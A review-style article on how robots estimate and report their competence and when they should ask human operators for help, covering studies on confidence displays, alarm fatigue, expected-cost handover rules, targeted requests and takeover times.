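*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) also found that novices in particular ignored the robot's stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because the report covers only the robot's abilities. "Bad confidence" is a reason to take over only if the operator can drive better than the robot. A novice who reads it may overestimate their own driving or reasonably doubt that taking over would help. A report that compared the robot's chances with the operator's record would be more useful in both cases.

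### Updating the report during the mission

A report made before the mission becomes outdated if something falls across the robot's path. Conlon and other researchers tried to solve this in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024). Rerunning the simulations behind the report took 46 seconds on average, too long to repeat constantly. Their robot first makes a check that takes about 3 milliseconds, and runs new simulations only if its surroundings are surprising.

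The check compares the robot's measured position with the positions its model predicted. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one that occurred. Suppose the model gave a 60 per cent chance of the robot being on the path, 30 per cent of it being slightly off and 10 per cent of it being far off. The result is 1 if the robot is on the path, 0.4 if it is slightly off and 0.1 if it is far off. The robot does this for several measurements and uses the lowest result. If that falls below a threshold, it simulates the rest of the mission again and updates the report.

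On a real wheeled robot, the check averaged 0.91 when the model included the sandbags on the floor, 0.60 when it didn't, and 0.26 when a cardboard box blocked the way. Like a novelty score, the check doesn't show whether the surprise makes the mission harder. The new simulations are meant to determine that, an advantage over an alarm that only signals something unusual.

The researchers then demonstrated the whole system in ten runs with a box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, and after the new simulations the screen showed "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove the robot around the box and handed back control, the report changed to "very good confidence", and the robot reached the goal. But the supervisor was Conlon, who knew the system and expected the box. Most people would probably have taken over just from seeing the robot stopped in front of a box on camera.

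Conlon has since run a study with 21 people and a live robot that updated its report while it explored an area. The study examined whether the reports help people divide their attention between the robot and other work, but the project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, gives no results.

### Confidence in single recommendations

Wolff studied a robot's stated confidence in individual pieces of advice. Volunteers guided the robot through a damaged building on the online game platform Roblox and decided what help each victim needed: none, a first-aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation. The robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled, recommended one of these four options. In one of the two missions, it also said how confident it was in each recommendation.

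The abstract states that trust was higher with confidence information, but the difference wasn't significant. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.34 with confidence information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. Wolff acknowledges that the sample was too small and that the second mission turned out to be harder.

People followed between 70 and 72 per cent of the recommendations in all conditions. Wolff considers this appropriate reliance because the recommendations were right 70 per cent of the time. But the two percentages can match even if people follow the wrong advice, as in this example with 20 recommendations:

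| | Good operator | Poor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 14 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Share of recommendations followed | 70% | 70% |

The good operator makes no mistakes about whether to accept the advice, and the poor operator makes 12. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

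Wolff had also told participants that the robot was right about 70 per cent of the time, so they may have followed about that share of its advice. Wolff set the robot's confidence at random for each victim, so it couldn't have helped participants choose which recommendations to follow. The robot's errors came from things such as fire or dust that participants could spot for themselves. The experiment therefore leaves open whether useful confidence information would improve reliance.

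Wolff also describes a 2016 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people who saw only a robot's confidence felt they understood how it made decisions, although the display didn't show how. Any uncertainty score shown without an explanation carries the same risk, because an operator who feels well informed may not look for a cause such as a knocked camera.

### Status, reasons and predictions

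Boyce and colleagues tested whether people understand a robot better when they see more than its current state. They showed 45 students a simulated ground vehicle travelling with a group of soldiers. Each student saw one of three displays:

- The status display showed the condition of the vehicle's sensors, battery, mechanics and communications in green, yellow or red.
- The reasoning display added zones on the map that helped or endangered the vehicle, such as rough terrain or an area under shelling.
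- The projection display also showed the vehicle's expected condition at the end of the route, and used fainter zones to mark uncertain information.

The students answered questions during six simulated missions. The table shows the share of correct answers to three of the eight questions, and how much trust, as measured by one of the questionnaires, changed over the session.

| | Status | Reasoning | Projection |
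|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| Why did resources fall? | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Change in trust score | −1.9 | +3.5 | −1.4 |

People using the reasoning display could answer the question about causes, but those using the status display couldn't because it didn't show the hazards. Boyce and colleagues rightly left such questions out when they compared all three groups. On four questions that every group could answer, the groups' average scores were between 76 and 78 per cent. Workload didn't differ significantly either.

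Showing predictions and uncertainty had no measurable further benefit. Asked which parts of the display they found useful, 12 of the 15 people with the projection display named the current status and three named the hazard zones. Nobody named the uncertainty or the predicted status. This is some evidence against adding uncertainty to a display just because it is available. But none of the eight questions was about uncertainty or the vehicle's future condition, so people had little reason to use that information. Participants also couldn't take control of the vehicle, so the experiment measured understanding and trust but not reliance.

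### Confident novices

Jiang and colleagues studied how people supervise a robot without confidence information. Their 27 participants watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. They could see its map, planned path, camera images and technical status. In each tunnel they could help once by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The recording then ended, and the researchers simulated what would have happened next.

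The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, whereas experienced participants gave it more time to recover. One participant realised afterwards that the robot would probably have solved the problem if they had waited longer.

Robots explored more of the tunnels with help from intermediate and experienced participants than they did alone. Help from novices did not significantly improve exploration on average, and some novices made it worse. In one tunnel, the robot worked well until near the end and covered more ground alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake was choosing a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed.

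Novices nevertheless rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced participants and 4.2 for intermediate ones. These ratings came from only 19 people, seven of them novices. The statistical tests also appear to treat each person's four interventions as independent, so the differences between groups may be less certain than they look.

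Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. A request based on a good score might stop novices from stepping in too early, but it wouldn't help them decide what to do. In one tunnel, novices and intermediate participants sent the robot into the narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck. Similarly, an operator who takes over from a robot arm at the right moment can still make a mistake, such as knocking over the glass.

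*Q-OIL* (2026) found similar behaviour with learned robot policies. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised simulated robots while the robots learned three tasks. The operators tended to step in when progress stalled, and their corrections were often worse than the actions the robot eventually learned. A stall is easy to see, so a score would help such operators most when the robot fails but keeps moving.

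### What people want to know besides success rates

Robot developers usually publish how often a robot succeeds at each task. Sheidlower and colleagues tested what else people without robotics training want to know before they let a robot attempt a job at home. In the online part of their study, 112 people read about 16 tasks from published tests of learned policies. The descriptions gave different combinations of four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate and most likely failure on the task, and its actual success rate and a typical failure on a similar task. Participants then watched the robot succeed or fail.

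Sheidlower and colleagues found that each kind of information made people feel better informed. Afterwards, 84 per cent rated the success rate on a similar task as useful, and 79 per cent rated the estimated success rate as useful. Fewer people, 71 and 63 per cent, found the two descriptions of failures useful. High success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, but descriptions of failures did not. The descriptions can still be valuable as warnings, as in the example of the vase.

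Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9 per cent of the time. This is a weak result, because the robots succeeded at about 66 per cent of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have been right more often. The researchers asked how far people agreed that the robot would succeed, rather than for a yes-or-no prediction, and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, which may partly explain the low accuracy.

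The estimates were also unrealistically accurate, because the researchers took success rates that developers had measured and labelled them as the robot's estimates. A real policy's estimates could be far less accurate. Among participants, 30 said they preferred estimates and 31 said they preferred real data. Some pointed out that a success rate from another task is useful only if the tasks are similar enough.

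People also asked how bad a failure would be, whether the robot could recover from it, how fast and strong the robot is, and how well it would work in a different room. The 14 people who watched a real arm raised more practical concerns, such as how much space the arm needs and whether a falling can would damage a tiled floor. An uncertainty score contains none of this information, so it might be the same for a plastic mug over a carpet as for a wine glass over tiles, even though the operator should stand much closer to the glass.

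### Live scores from learned policies

Few experiments have shown operators a live score from a learned policy while they supervised it. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that earlier research on robots that ask for help mostly used simulated tasks and supervisors. Simulated supervisors always respond, never get bored and don't misread the display, so experiments with them can't show whether people rely on a score appropriately.

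The closest experiments differ from ordinary supervision. The inflatable sleeve of Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues conveyed a learned policy's real uncertainty, but people used it while teaching the robot. In SPIRIT, the live uncertainty concerned the position of a valve, not the robot's choice of actions. *REALM* compared two systems. In one, the operator took over when a learned policy's actions had high variance. The researchers tuned this system by hand to request help when the robot needed it and not otherwise. They didn't compare it with the same robot without a score, so the study can't show what effect the score had.

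It is therefore largely untested whether operators who see a score choose better moments to step in than operators who see only the robot. It is also unclear whether they would notice a failure while the score is low, or whether harmless novelty, such as new wallpaper, would make them take over needlessly. Researchers could test this by giving some operators the real score, some a score from an unrelated rollout and some no score, much as Conlon and colleagues did with their reports. They would have to count needed and needless interventions separately. If operators with the unrelated score did as well as those with the real one, the display might only be making them more attentive.

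### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people get too many alarms that don't need a response, and it may make them respond more slowly or stop responding. Robots that rarely fail are especially likely to cause it, because most of their alarms may be false. An operator may reasonably ignore some alarms if seven in ten are false and checking each one means leaving another robot unattended. The habit becomes dangerous when it carries over to alarms about hazards such as hot water or a falling glass.

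One way to reduce the load is to send an alert only when a person can help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trained a system in simulation to predict how well a robot was doing on its own and how useful help would be. When the robot was doing badly, the system was more likely to send an alert if it predicted that help would be useful. In a study with people and a physical robot, this led to fewer alerts, less workload and better performance. The robot also made more progress per alert. Ratings of trust and of the alerts' usefulness didn't differ significantly, so those ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

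Participants still decided when to step in mainly by watching whether the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to places it had explored. They may have treated the alerts as a reason to check on the robot rather than to take over, which is sensible when many alarms are false.

Fewer alerts should reduce alarm fatigue, but measuring the effect requires observing the same people for longer. Wolff's sessions lasted about an hour and a half and Boyce and colleagues' sessions about two hours, and the tasks kept participants busy. A warehouse operator might get the same false alarm every day for months. To measure fatigue there, researchers would have to record how often and how quickly the operator checks the robot after an alarm, and whether the operator responds more slowly to real failures in the tenth week than in the first.

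## Deciding when to hand over control

An operator can watch the robot and step in when something looks wrong, or do other work until the robot signals for help. Watching catches failures that no score detects, such as an arm that moves smoothly towards the shelf without the cup, but it takes all of one person's attention. Relying on the signal leaves the operator free for other tasks, but a failure with a low score goes unnoticed unless somebody happens to look. In both arrangements, a handover is only worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes.

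### The expected-cost rule

Suppose the robot fails with probability *p* if it carries on, and a failure costs F. A handover costs H in human time, and the operator may also fail, with probability *q*. The robot should hand over when

p · F > H + q · F

Suppose a broken cup costs 100, the operator's time costs 5, and the operator fails in 5 per cent of takeovers. A handover then costs 5 + 0.05 × 100 = 10 on average. Carrying on costs 100*p* on average, where *p* is the robot's probability of failure, so the robot should hand over control when *p* is above 10 per cent.

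Dividing the rule by F gives the threshold *q* + H/F. The table shows how it moves with the situation.

| Situation | Failure cost | Human time | Human failure rate | Ask above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup in the example | 100 | 5 | 5% | 10% |
| Plastic mug over a carpet | 10 | 5 | 5% | 55% |
| Kettle of hot water | 1,000 | 5 | 5% | 5.5% |
| Operator busy with another robot | 100 | 20 | 5% | 25% |
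| Remote operator with a poor view | 100 | 5 | 30% | 35% |

The threshold never falls below the operator's failure rate, because the robot shouldn't hand over to someone more likely to fail, however serious the failure would be. For the same reason, referral to a stronger policy only helped where that policy could handle the situation. The fourth row is a crude model of a busy operator, because the loss from waiting depends on how many requests are already in the queue.

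The rule also shows why an alarm can be worth acting on even if most alarms are false. In the earlier example of 1,000 rollouts with 50 failures, the detector raised 135 alarms, of which 40 were real. Handing over at each alarm costs 135 × 10 = 1,350, and the 10 failures without an alarm cost another 1,000. The total is 2,350, compared with 5,000 if the robot never hands over and 10,000 if the operator does every attempt. This assumes that the alarms come before the failures and that the operator does as well on the difficult attempts as on the others.

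### When the score understates the risk

Most uncertainty and novelty scores aren't probabilities, so before using one to decide when to hand over control, engineers would have to count how often attempts failed after a similar score. A conformal threshold doesn't replace this step, because it limits false alarms without accounting for how serious a failure would be.

Suppose the robot estimates a 4 per cent chance of dropping the wine glass, but it actually drops it 20 per cent of the time. The robot carries on because 4 per cent is below the 10 per cent threshold. Over 100 glasses, it breaks 20, at a cost of 2,000. Handing over every time would have cost 1,000, with 500 for the operator's time and 500 for the five glasses the operator would break.

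The opposite mistake does less harm. If the estimate is 20 per cent and the true figure is 4 per cent, each handover loses 10, when carrying on would have lost 4 on average. With these figures, a needless request can waste at most 10, but failing to make a needed one can waste up to 90. Engineers who doubt their estimates should therefore lean towards having the robot ask.

Lowering the threshold works well if the estimates are all too low by the same factor. If every estimate is a fifth of the true value, a threshold of 2 per cent gives the same decisions as a threshold of 10 per cent on the true values. But if the estimates are right for mugs and too low only for glasses, a threshold low enough to flag the glasses will also produce many needless requests about mugs. The engineers would then need failure data for glasses, or a better score.

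In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) had six small open vision-language models decide when to ask a person for help after a simulated robot arm failed at a task. Each model could choose a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask first. The penalty was 1 for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong one and 3 for a question. The person's answers were scripted to name the true cause 80 per cent of the time, be useless 15 per cent of the time and name a wrong cause 5 per cent of the time.

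At these costs, a model should ask if its diagnosis is less than about 59 per cent likely to be right. Acting costs 7.0 on average and asking 5.4 when accuracy is 40 per cent, but at 80 per cent acting costs 3.0 and asking 4.8. The threshold rises to 82 per cent if a question costs 1, and if it costs 10 the model should never ask.

None of the models adjusted its requests sensibly to the cost. Three asked every time, whatever the cost, and one asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the cost was low. Their stated confidence was no help either. On failed grasps, one model always gave its confidence as 50 out of 100, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that it couldn't determine the cause. Larger models may well do better, but for now Pathak and Krishna sensibly recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy and explicit costs.

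### Do requests work better than watching?

In *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy*, Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues first looked for a good trigger for handing control to a person. They then compared having the robot request a handover with having the person watch it. Their simulated four-legged robot had to find a tennis ball in a maze without stepping into a trap. It had learned by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. The researchers stopped its training early in each of 200 mazes, so that about 8 per cent of its chosen actions would not lead to the ball within 30 moves.

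They compared four measures of the robot's confidence:

- **Visits:** how often the robot had been in the same situation during training.
- **Choice difficulty:** how much better the best action looked than the second best.
- **Gaussian choice difficulty:** the same comparison, with an optimistic estimate of each action's value.
- **Historical upper bound:** how close the current estimate of an action's value was to the upper end of its 20 most recent estimates. A small gap suggests that the estimate has settled.

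Each measure triggered a handover in the 15 per cent of situations where confidence was lowest. The historical upper bound caught 82.7 per cent of the bad actions, compared with 67.3 per cent for choice difficulty and 28.9 per cent for the Gaussian version. Counting visits worked worst overall, because the robot had visited the area around its starting point most often, whether or not it had learned to act well there. Choice difficulty gave false alarms when two actions were equally good.

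Even the best measure caused needless interruptions. It did not flag 90.9 per cent of the good actions, but good actions were so common that only about 45 per cent of the flagged situations involved a bad action.

Seven people then supervised the robot while matching pairs of cards on a second monitor. In one two-minute round, they had to notice themselves when the robot needed help. In the other, the robot beeped for help and waited whenever the historical upper bound indicated low confidence. The robot found 24.0 balls on average with requests and 19.3 without. People also matched slightly more cards with requests, but the difference wasn't significant. All seven found it more mentally tiring to watch for problems than to respond to requests. When they had to watch, people who frequently checked the robot lost time on the cards, and those who concentrated on the cards left the robot stuck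 for longer.

The experiment is weak evidence because it tested seven people in two-minute rounds. It also doesn't show how much the confidence measure contributed, because beeps at random moments might have reminded people to look too.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* addresses this better, because its 20 participants supervised a real four-legged robot with no alerts, with simple alerts and with learned alerts. They also had to check the robot's labels for objects it had detected. The simple alerts came when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

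| | No alerts | Simple alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored in 10 minutes | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Simple alerts made people's work easier but increased the explored area only slightly. Most of the gain in exploration came from choosing better moments to ask. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards requests, because the second task kept people from watching closely. An operator with nothing else to do might notice most problems without any alert.

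The learned system also accounts for what happens after a request, unlike the expected-cost rule, which treats each decision separately. In simulation, it did better than a rule that requested help whenever the robot's predicted progress was low and the predicted benefit of help was high enough. With simulated novices, the robot explored 217 m² using the learned system and 205 m² using the simpler rule. Looking ahead may be useful if a robot can recover on its own within a few seconds, or if waiting would make the problem harder to fix.

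### Asking only at the difficult step

A robot arm may need help for only a small part of a task. He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, identify that part from the way a diffusion policy generates its actions. Such a policy turns noise into actions much as a flow-matching policy does, but its network predicts the noise to remove at each step. The score needs no second network:

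1. Sample positions close to the gripper's current position.
2. Treat each position as a nearly finished action and let the network predict the noise in it. Each prediction is an arrow related to where the policy wants the gripper to go.
3. Sort the arrows into groups with similar directions, using whichever number of groups fits best.
4. Measure how far the groups point apart and how much the arrows vary within each group.

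The formula is

uncertainty = D + α · Var

D is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of groups, where θ is the angle between their average arrows. For each pair, 1 − cos θ is 0 if the average arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Var is the average variance within the groups, and the constant α sets its weight.

The arm requests help when the score reaches the 95th percentile of scores on held-out data. The operator then controls it for four steps at a time until the score drops. The researchers counted how many steps of human control the arm needed to succeed in every attempt. The last column shows this count divided by four, which estimates the number of requests.

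| Task | Steps in a full attempt | Steps under human control | Approximate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift unfamiliar objects (simulated) | 77 | 16.9 | 4 |
| Put one cup inside another (simulated) | 148 | 5.4 | 1 |
| Open the right drawer (simulated) | 115 | 8.0 | 2 |
| Lift unfamiliar objects (real) | 80 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Stack two small dishes (real) | 112 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Push a cup to the right place (real) | 99 | 6.5 | 2 |
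| Place a nut on its mount (real) | 49 | 8.4 | 2 |

The best of three other methods needed between 16 and 30 steps on the simulated tasks. The timing of the requests also made sense. The arm picked up the first cup without help, then asked for help when it had to line that cup up with the second, which its cameras couldn't show clearly. The plain variance of the policy's actions was highest while the arm was approaching the first cup and low when the arm failed to insert the cup.

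The drawer task shows a strength and a weakness of the score. The policy had learned to open three drawers, but nobody told it which one to open. Its arrows pointed to different drawers, so it requested help, and the operator only had to steer it towards the right one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the policy need not be uncertain here, since it can open any of the drawers. The same score would make an arm request help choosing a route around a bottle, even if both routes are safe. Velocity-field disagreement avoids such requests, but it might not trigger one in the drawer task either.

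An operator's help can also reduce the number of later requests, a benefit that the expected-cost rule leaves out. Further training on 80 steps of human control raised unaided success at lifting unfamiliar objects from 16 to 63 per cent, while 132 steps of complete demonstrations raised it only to 31 per cent.

The tests measured steps and successes, but not how long the arm waited or how tiring the interruptions were. Two requests per attempt are acceptable if one person looks after one arm. But if the arm makes 60 attempts an hour, the operator gets a request every 30 seconds and might as well watch it constantly.

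### Asking for less than full control

A handover needn't mean taking the controls. If the arm can't decide between two free places on the shelf, pressing a button is enough. *REALM* estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each kind of help and prefers the kind that demands least of the operator. It samples 50 forecasts of the robot's movement and considers four options:

- **No help:** all the variation among the forecasts remains.
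- **A choice:** the operator picks one of two groups of forecasts, and only the variation within the groups remains.
- **A correction:** the operator controls the direction in which the forecasts vary most, and the robot controls the rest.
- **Full remote control:** only the inaccuracy of the operator's hand remains.

The value of an option *m* is

V(m) = λₘ · (h_max − hₘ)/(h_max − h_min)

where hₘ is the average entropy that would remain, h_max is the highest possible entropy and h_min is the entropy under full remote control. The fraction is 1 if the help removes all the uncertainty it can. The factor λₘ is lower for options that need more human effort. The table applies the factors from the robot experiment to an arm with two free places on the shelf, with invented values for the fraction.

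| Option | Factor λ | Uncertainty removed (fraction) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Choice | 0.954 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Correction | 0.885 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Full remote control | 0.862 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The arm asks the operator to make a choice. Full remote control always has a value of 0.862, so the robot requests it only when no easier option reaches that value.

In simulated navigation with known types of uncertainty, the method identified every point where the robot needed a choice. It was also correct at 86 per cent of the steps that needed no help, 81 per cent of those that needed a correction and 87 per cent of those that needed remote control.

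In the study with ten people, a real robot arm picked up a part, fitted it into a holder and dropped it into a red or blue bin. The policy had no camera, so only the person could see the position of the part, the angle of the holder and the colour. With the new method, people needed significantly less time and input than with a system that always requested full remote control, and seven of the ten preferred the new method. Workload didn't differ significantly. Part of the reduction in input was inevitable, because the researchers counted each step of remote control as five units and each step of correction as one.

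The method assumes that the arm needs help when its forecasts vary and that the person knows the right answer. The experiment guaranteed both. An arm choosing between two equally good places on the shelf would request help it didn't need, but the person would only have to press a button. If the forecasts agreed but were wrong, the arm would not request help.

A robot can also ask about its plan before it moves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early system that does this. A language model lists four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If several options lie above a conformal threshold, which KnowNo sets from 400 labelled examples, the robot asks the person to choose. For example, if somebody asks the robot to put a bowl in the microwave and the counter has a plastic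 bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which. Uncertainty-aware policy steering later applied the same method to predicted outcomes.

In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87 per cent of trials, close to the target of 85. It completed 76 per cent of the tasks, because it sometimes made mistakes in carrying out the plan, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Without help, it completed 51 per cent. It asked for help in 67 per cent of trials, compared with 81 per cent for a simpler method that chose equally good plans. Both methods asked often because the researchers designed many of the instructions to be ambiguous or risky.

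The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Because KnowNo does not consider how serious a mistake would be, it asks for help whenever two plans remain, even if the wrong one would only put a cup in a different place.

### Suggesting another task

In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024) train a network to predict whether a policy will reach a given goal without a failure on the way. If the prediction for the requested goal is bad, the system searches for the most similar goal with a good prediction and proposes it to the user. For example, if a robot arm can't carry a wine glass safely, the system might propose a mug, which may do just as well.

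They tested this in simulation with an arm that had to lift a red mug, a red bowl or a brown bowl. The comparison was an ensemble of five policies that asked for help when its members disagreed. Each figure is a share of all attempts.

| | Ensemble | Prediction of success |
|---|---|---|
| Needless warnings | 33% | 13% |
| Failures without a warning | 5% | 12% |

Jeong and colleagues criticise the ensemble for handing over control too often. But in the cup example, a missed failure is ten times as bad as a handover, so the ensemble would be the better monitor there. The prediction has other advantages, because it comes before the arm moves and answering a suggestion takes less effort than steering an arm.

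Suggestions are useful only if they take into account what the user wants the object for. A red mug is similar to a red bowl for someone sorting the kitchen by colour, but perhaps not for someone who wants to drink soup. Twenty people from robotics laboratories marked which alternatives they would accept. When the system used a language model or learned preferences to judge similarity, its choices were acceptable in about 70 to 100 per cent of cases overall, including cases where the original goal was safe. For the red bowl, a simpler comparison of word meanings produced acceptable suggestions in only 2 per cent of the soup cases where the arm needed an alternative. For soup, 35 per cent of people wanted neither alternative to the red mug, so the robot should always let the user refuse.

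### When the reason for a request helps

An operator who only has to choose a drawer doesn't need to know how the robot computed its uncertainty. Knowing why the robot is uncertain helps when different causes require different kinds of help and the operator can't see which cause applies.

When an object slips, for example, the grip may be too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too smooth. In simulations by Pathak and Krishna, classifiers identified the cause in at most 55 per cent of cases from camera images, but in 99 per cent from force and gripper measurements. An operator watching a video would probably also struggle to tell these causes apart, although the researchers didn't test this. Including the force readings in a request for help could help the operator decide whether to grip harder or lift differently. The robot could also use the readings itself, which may make some requests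 unnecessary. Four of the six language models tested diagnosed slips better than simple guessing when given a ten-line summary of the measurements.

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which information helps people without robotics training find the cause of a robot's failure and its solution. Their simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Some people were told only that the robot couldn't find the object. Others were also told that the object was hidden from view, that the robot had just finished scanning its surroundings, or both. People given both details did best. Knowing that the object is hidden matters most here because it points to something people can do. These explanations were correct, whereas a novelty score can point to the wrong input.

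In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) studied people and a robot filling a shelf together. They found that success in resolving a failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation.

A correct reason doesn't help a person who doesn't understand its terms. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) used a browser game to give people the same written requests but different information. In one task, people had to connect two robot parts with invented names, but only some people saw the names on the parts.

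| The request contained | Success with labels | Success without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the parts' names | 89% | 7% |
| Names and visible features | 94% | 58% |
| Only visible features | 86% | 69% |

The researchers didn't assign the wording at random, so other differences between the requests may have contributed to the large effect. But the effect is plausible, because people without labels had no way to work out the names. An operator who knows the robot may need only the words "wrist camera", while a passer-by would also need to know where the camera is and what to do with it.

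The robot must also interpret the reply correctly. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, one language model chose the right repair in 79 per cent of cases when the person named a cause in the wording of the robot's list, but in 54 per cent when the person described what had happened, such as the object sliding out of the fingers. A second model did similarly badly, but the results for two others hardly changed. Offering the operator a few clearly worded answers would avoid much of this problem, provided that the operator can also reject them all and take control.

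## Taking over a robot in time

A robot's clear request for help is no use if it drops the cup it is carrying before the operator can take control. Takeover time, the time from the request until the operator is in control, is often longer than the warning a robot can give. If several robots request help at once, most of them also have to wait while the operator deals with the others.

### From the request to the return of control

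Most research on takeover time concerns self-driving cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes the few seconds after a car asks its driver to take over. The driver perceives the request, makes sense of the situation, chooses a response, moves hands and feet to the controls, and steers or brakes. A robot's operator goes through much the same stages, usually has to give control back afterwards, and needs different information at each stage.

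| Stage | What the operator needs | What a score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A signal that gets through during other work | It can set off the signal |
| Understand | A current view of the scene and the last few seconds of video | Separate scores for each input can suggest where to look |
| Take control | Confirmation of who is in control, and controls that match the robot's position | Nothing |
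| Act | The goal of the task and the kind of help required | Little, unless the system has also found a cause |
| Return control | Evidence that the policy can continue from here | A novelty score can reveal an unfamiliar position |

A score may be nearly as useful for deciding when to return control to the robot as for deciding when to take over. Suppose the operator has rescued the wine glass, and the gripper now holds it at an angle that no demonstrator used. The policy was not trained on this position, so it might drop the glass soon after it resumes. If the novelty score is still high, the operator can first move the arm to a more usual position. A low score is weaker evidence that returning control is safe, because the policy can also be wrong when its uncertainty is low.

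### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave them 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

The researchers also compared conditions within the same study, which is better evidence of what makes people faster or slower.

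| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and without another task | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
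| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. They are still plausible, because a person looking elsewhere can miss a light but will probably hear a beep.

Takeover time partly measures how much of a hurry people are in, since they take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues mention one experiment in which people had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people were given a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds, though they could surely have reacted faster. Braking for the sign required little understanding. An operator who has to work out why a gripper has stopped beside a glass has a harder job than either group.

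Practice also made people one second faster the second time they took over, and participants in an experiment usually expect something to happen. An operator whose robot last needed help three weeks ago may therefore be slower than the measured averages.

Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, covers 51 studies and reaches different figures. It found that alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7 per cent, whereas the 0.58 seconds in the table is only about a fifth of the overall average. It also links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, while Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed people down by about half a second. The times are therefore only a rough guide for cars and an even less reliable one for robot arms.

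Averages also obscure the slowest people, who matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that some people may have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grew with the average (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. Martens and Zhang add that the meta-analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. Timing stops as soon as the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, even if that was the wrong response.

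### Remote operators

Participants in these studies sat in a driver's seat with the road in front of them. A remote operator may first have to open the right robot's video and find out what it was doing, so 2.72 seconds is probably too low an estimate for remote operators.

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues with a simulated tunnel robot gives some idea of when remote operators step in, although the robot never asked for help and the experiment measured the decision to intervene, not takeover time. The researchers set the point at which a person should step in as the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds, and measured how much earlier or later each participant acted. The tunnel explained more of the variation in timing than the operator's expertise did (a partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.31 compared with 0.10).

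Ten seconds of patience costs little when a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but a cup can fall in less than one.

Fixing the problem can take far longer than taking control. In the SPIRIT experiment, novices without guidance needed about two and a half minutes to grasp a valve. Saving a second on the takeover hardly matters for such a task, as long as the robot can wait safely.

### Too little warning for a person

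LM-X, the policy that outputs its own variance, gave an average warning of 1.54 seconds before a failure began. The table compares this with average takeover times from the meta-analysis. FIPER's published alarm times can't be compared with these because they are measured from the start of the task.

| Condition | Takeover time | Time by which the person is late |
|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 0.71 s |
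| All conditions | 2.72 s | 1.18 s |
| Holding a device | 3.61 s | 2.07 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 2.41 s |

The average person would take over too late in every row, and would then still have to correct the problem. The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because a failure can begin some time before it does damage. For example, a gripper that has closed too high on a glass may hold it for several seconds before the glass slips.

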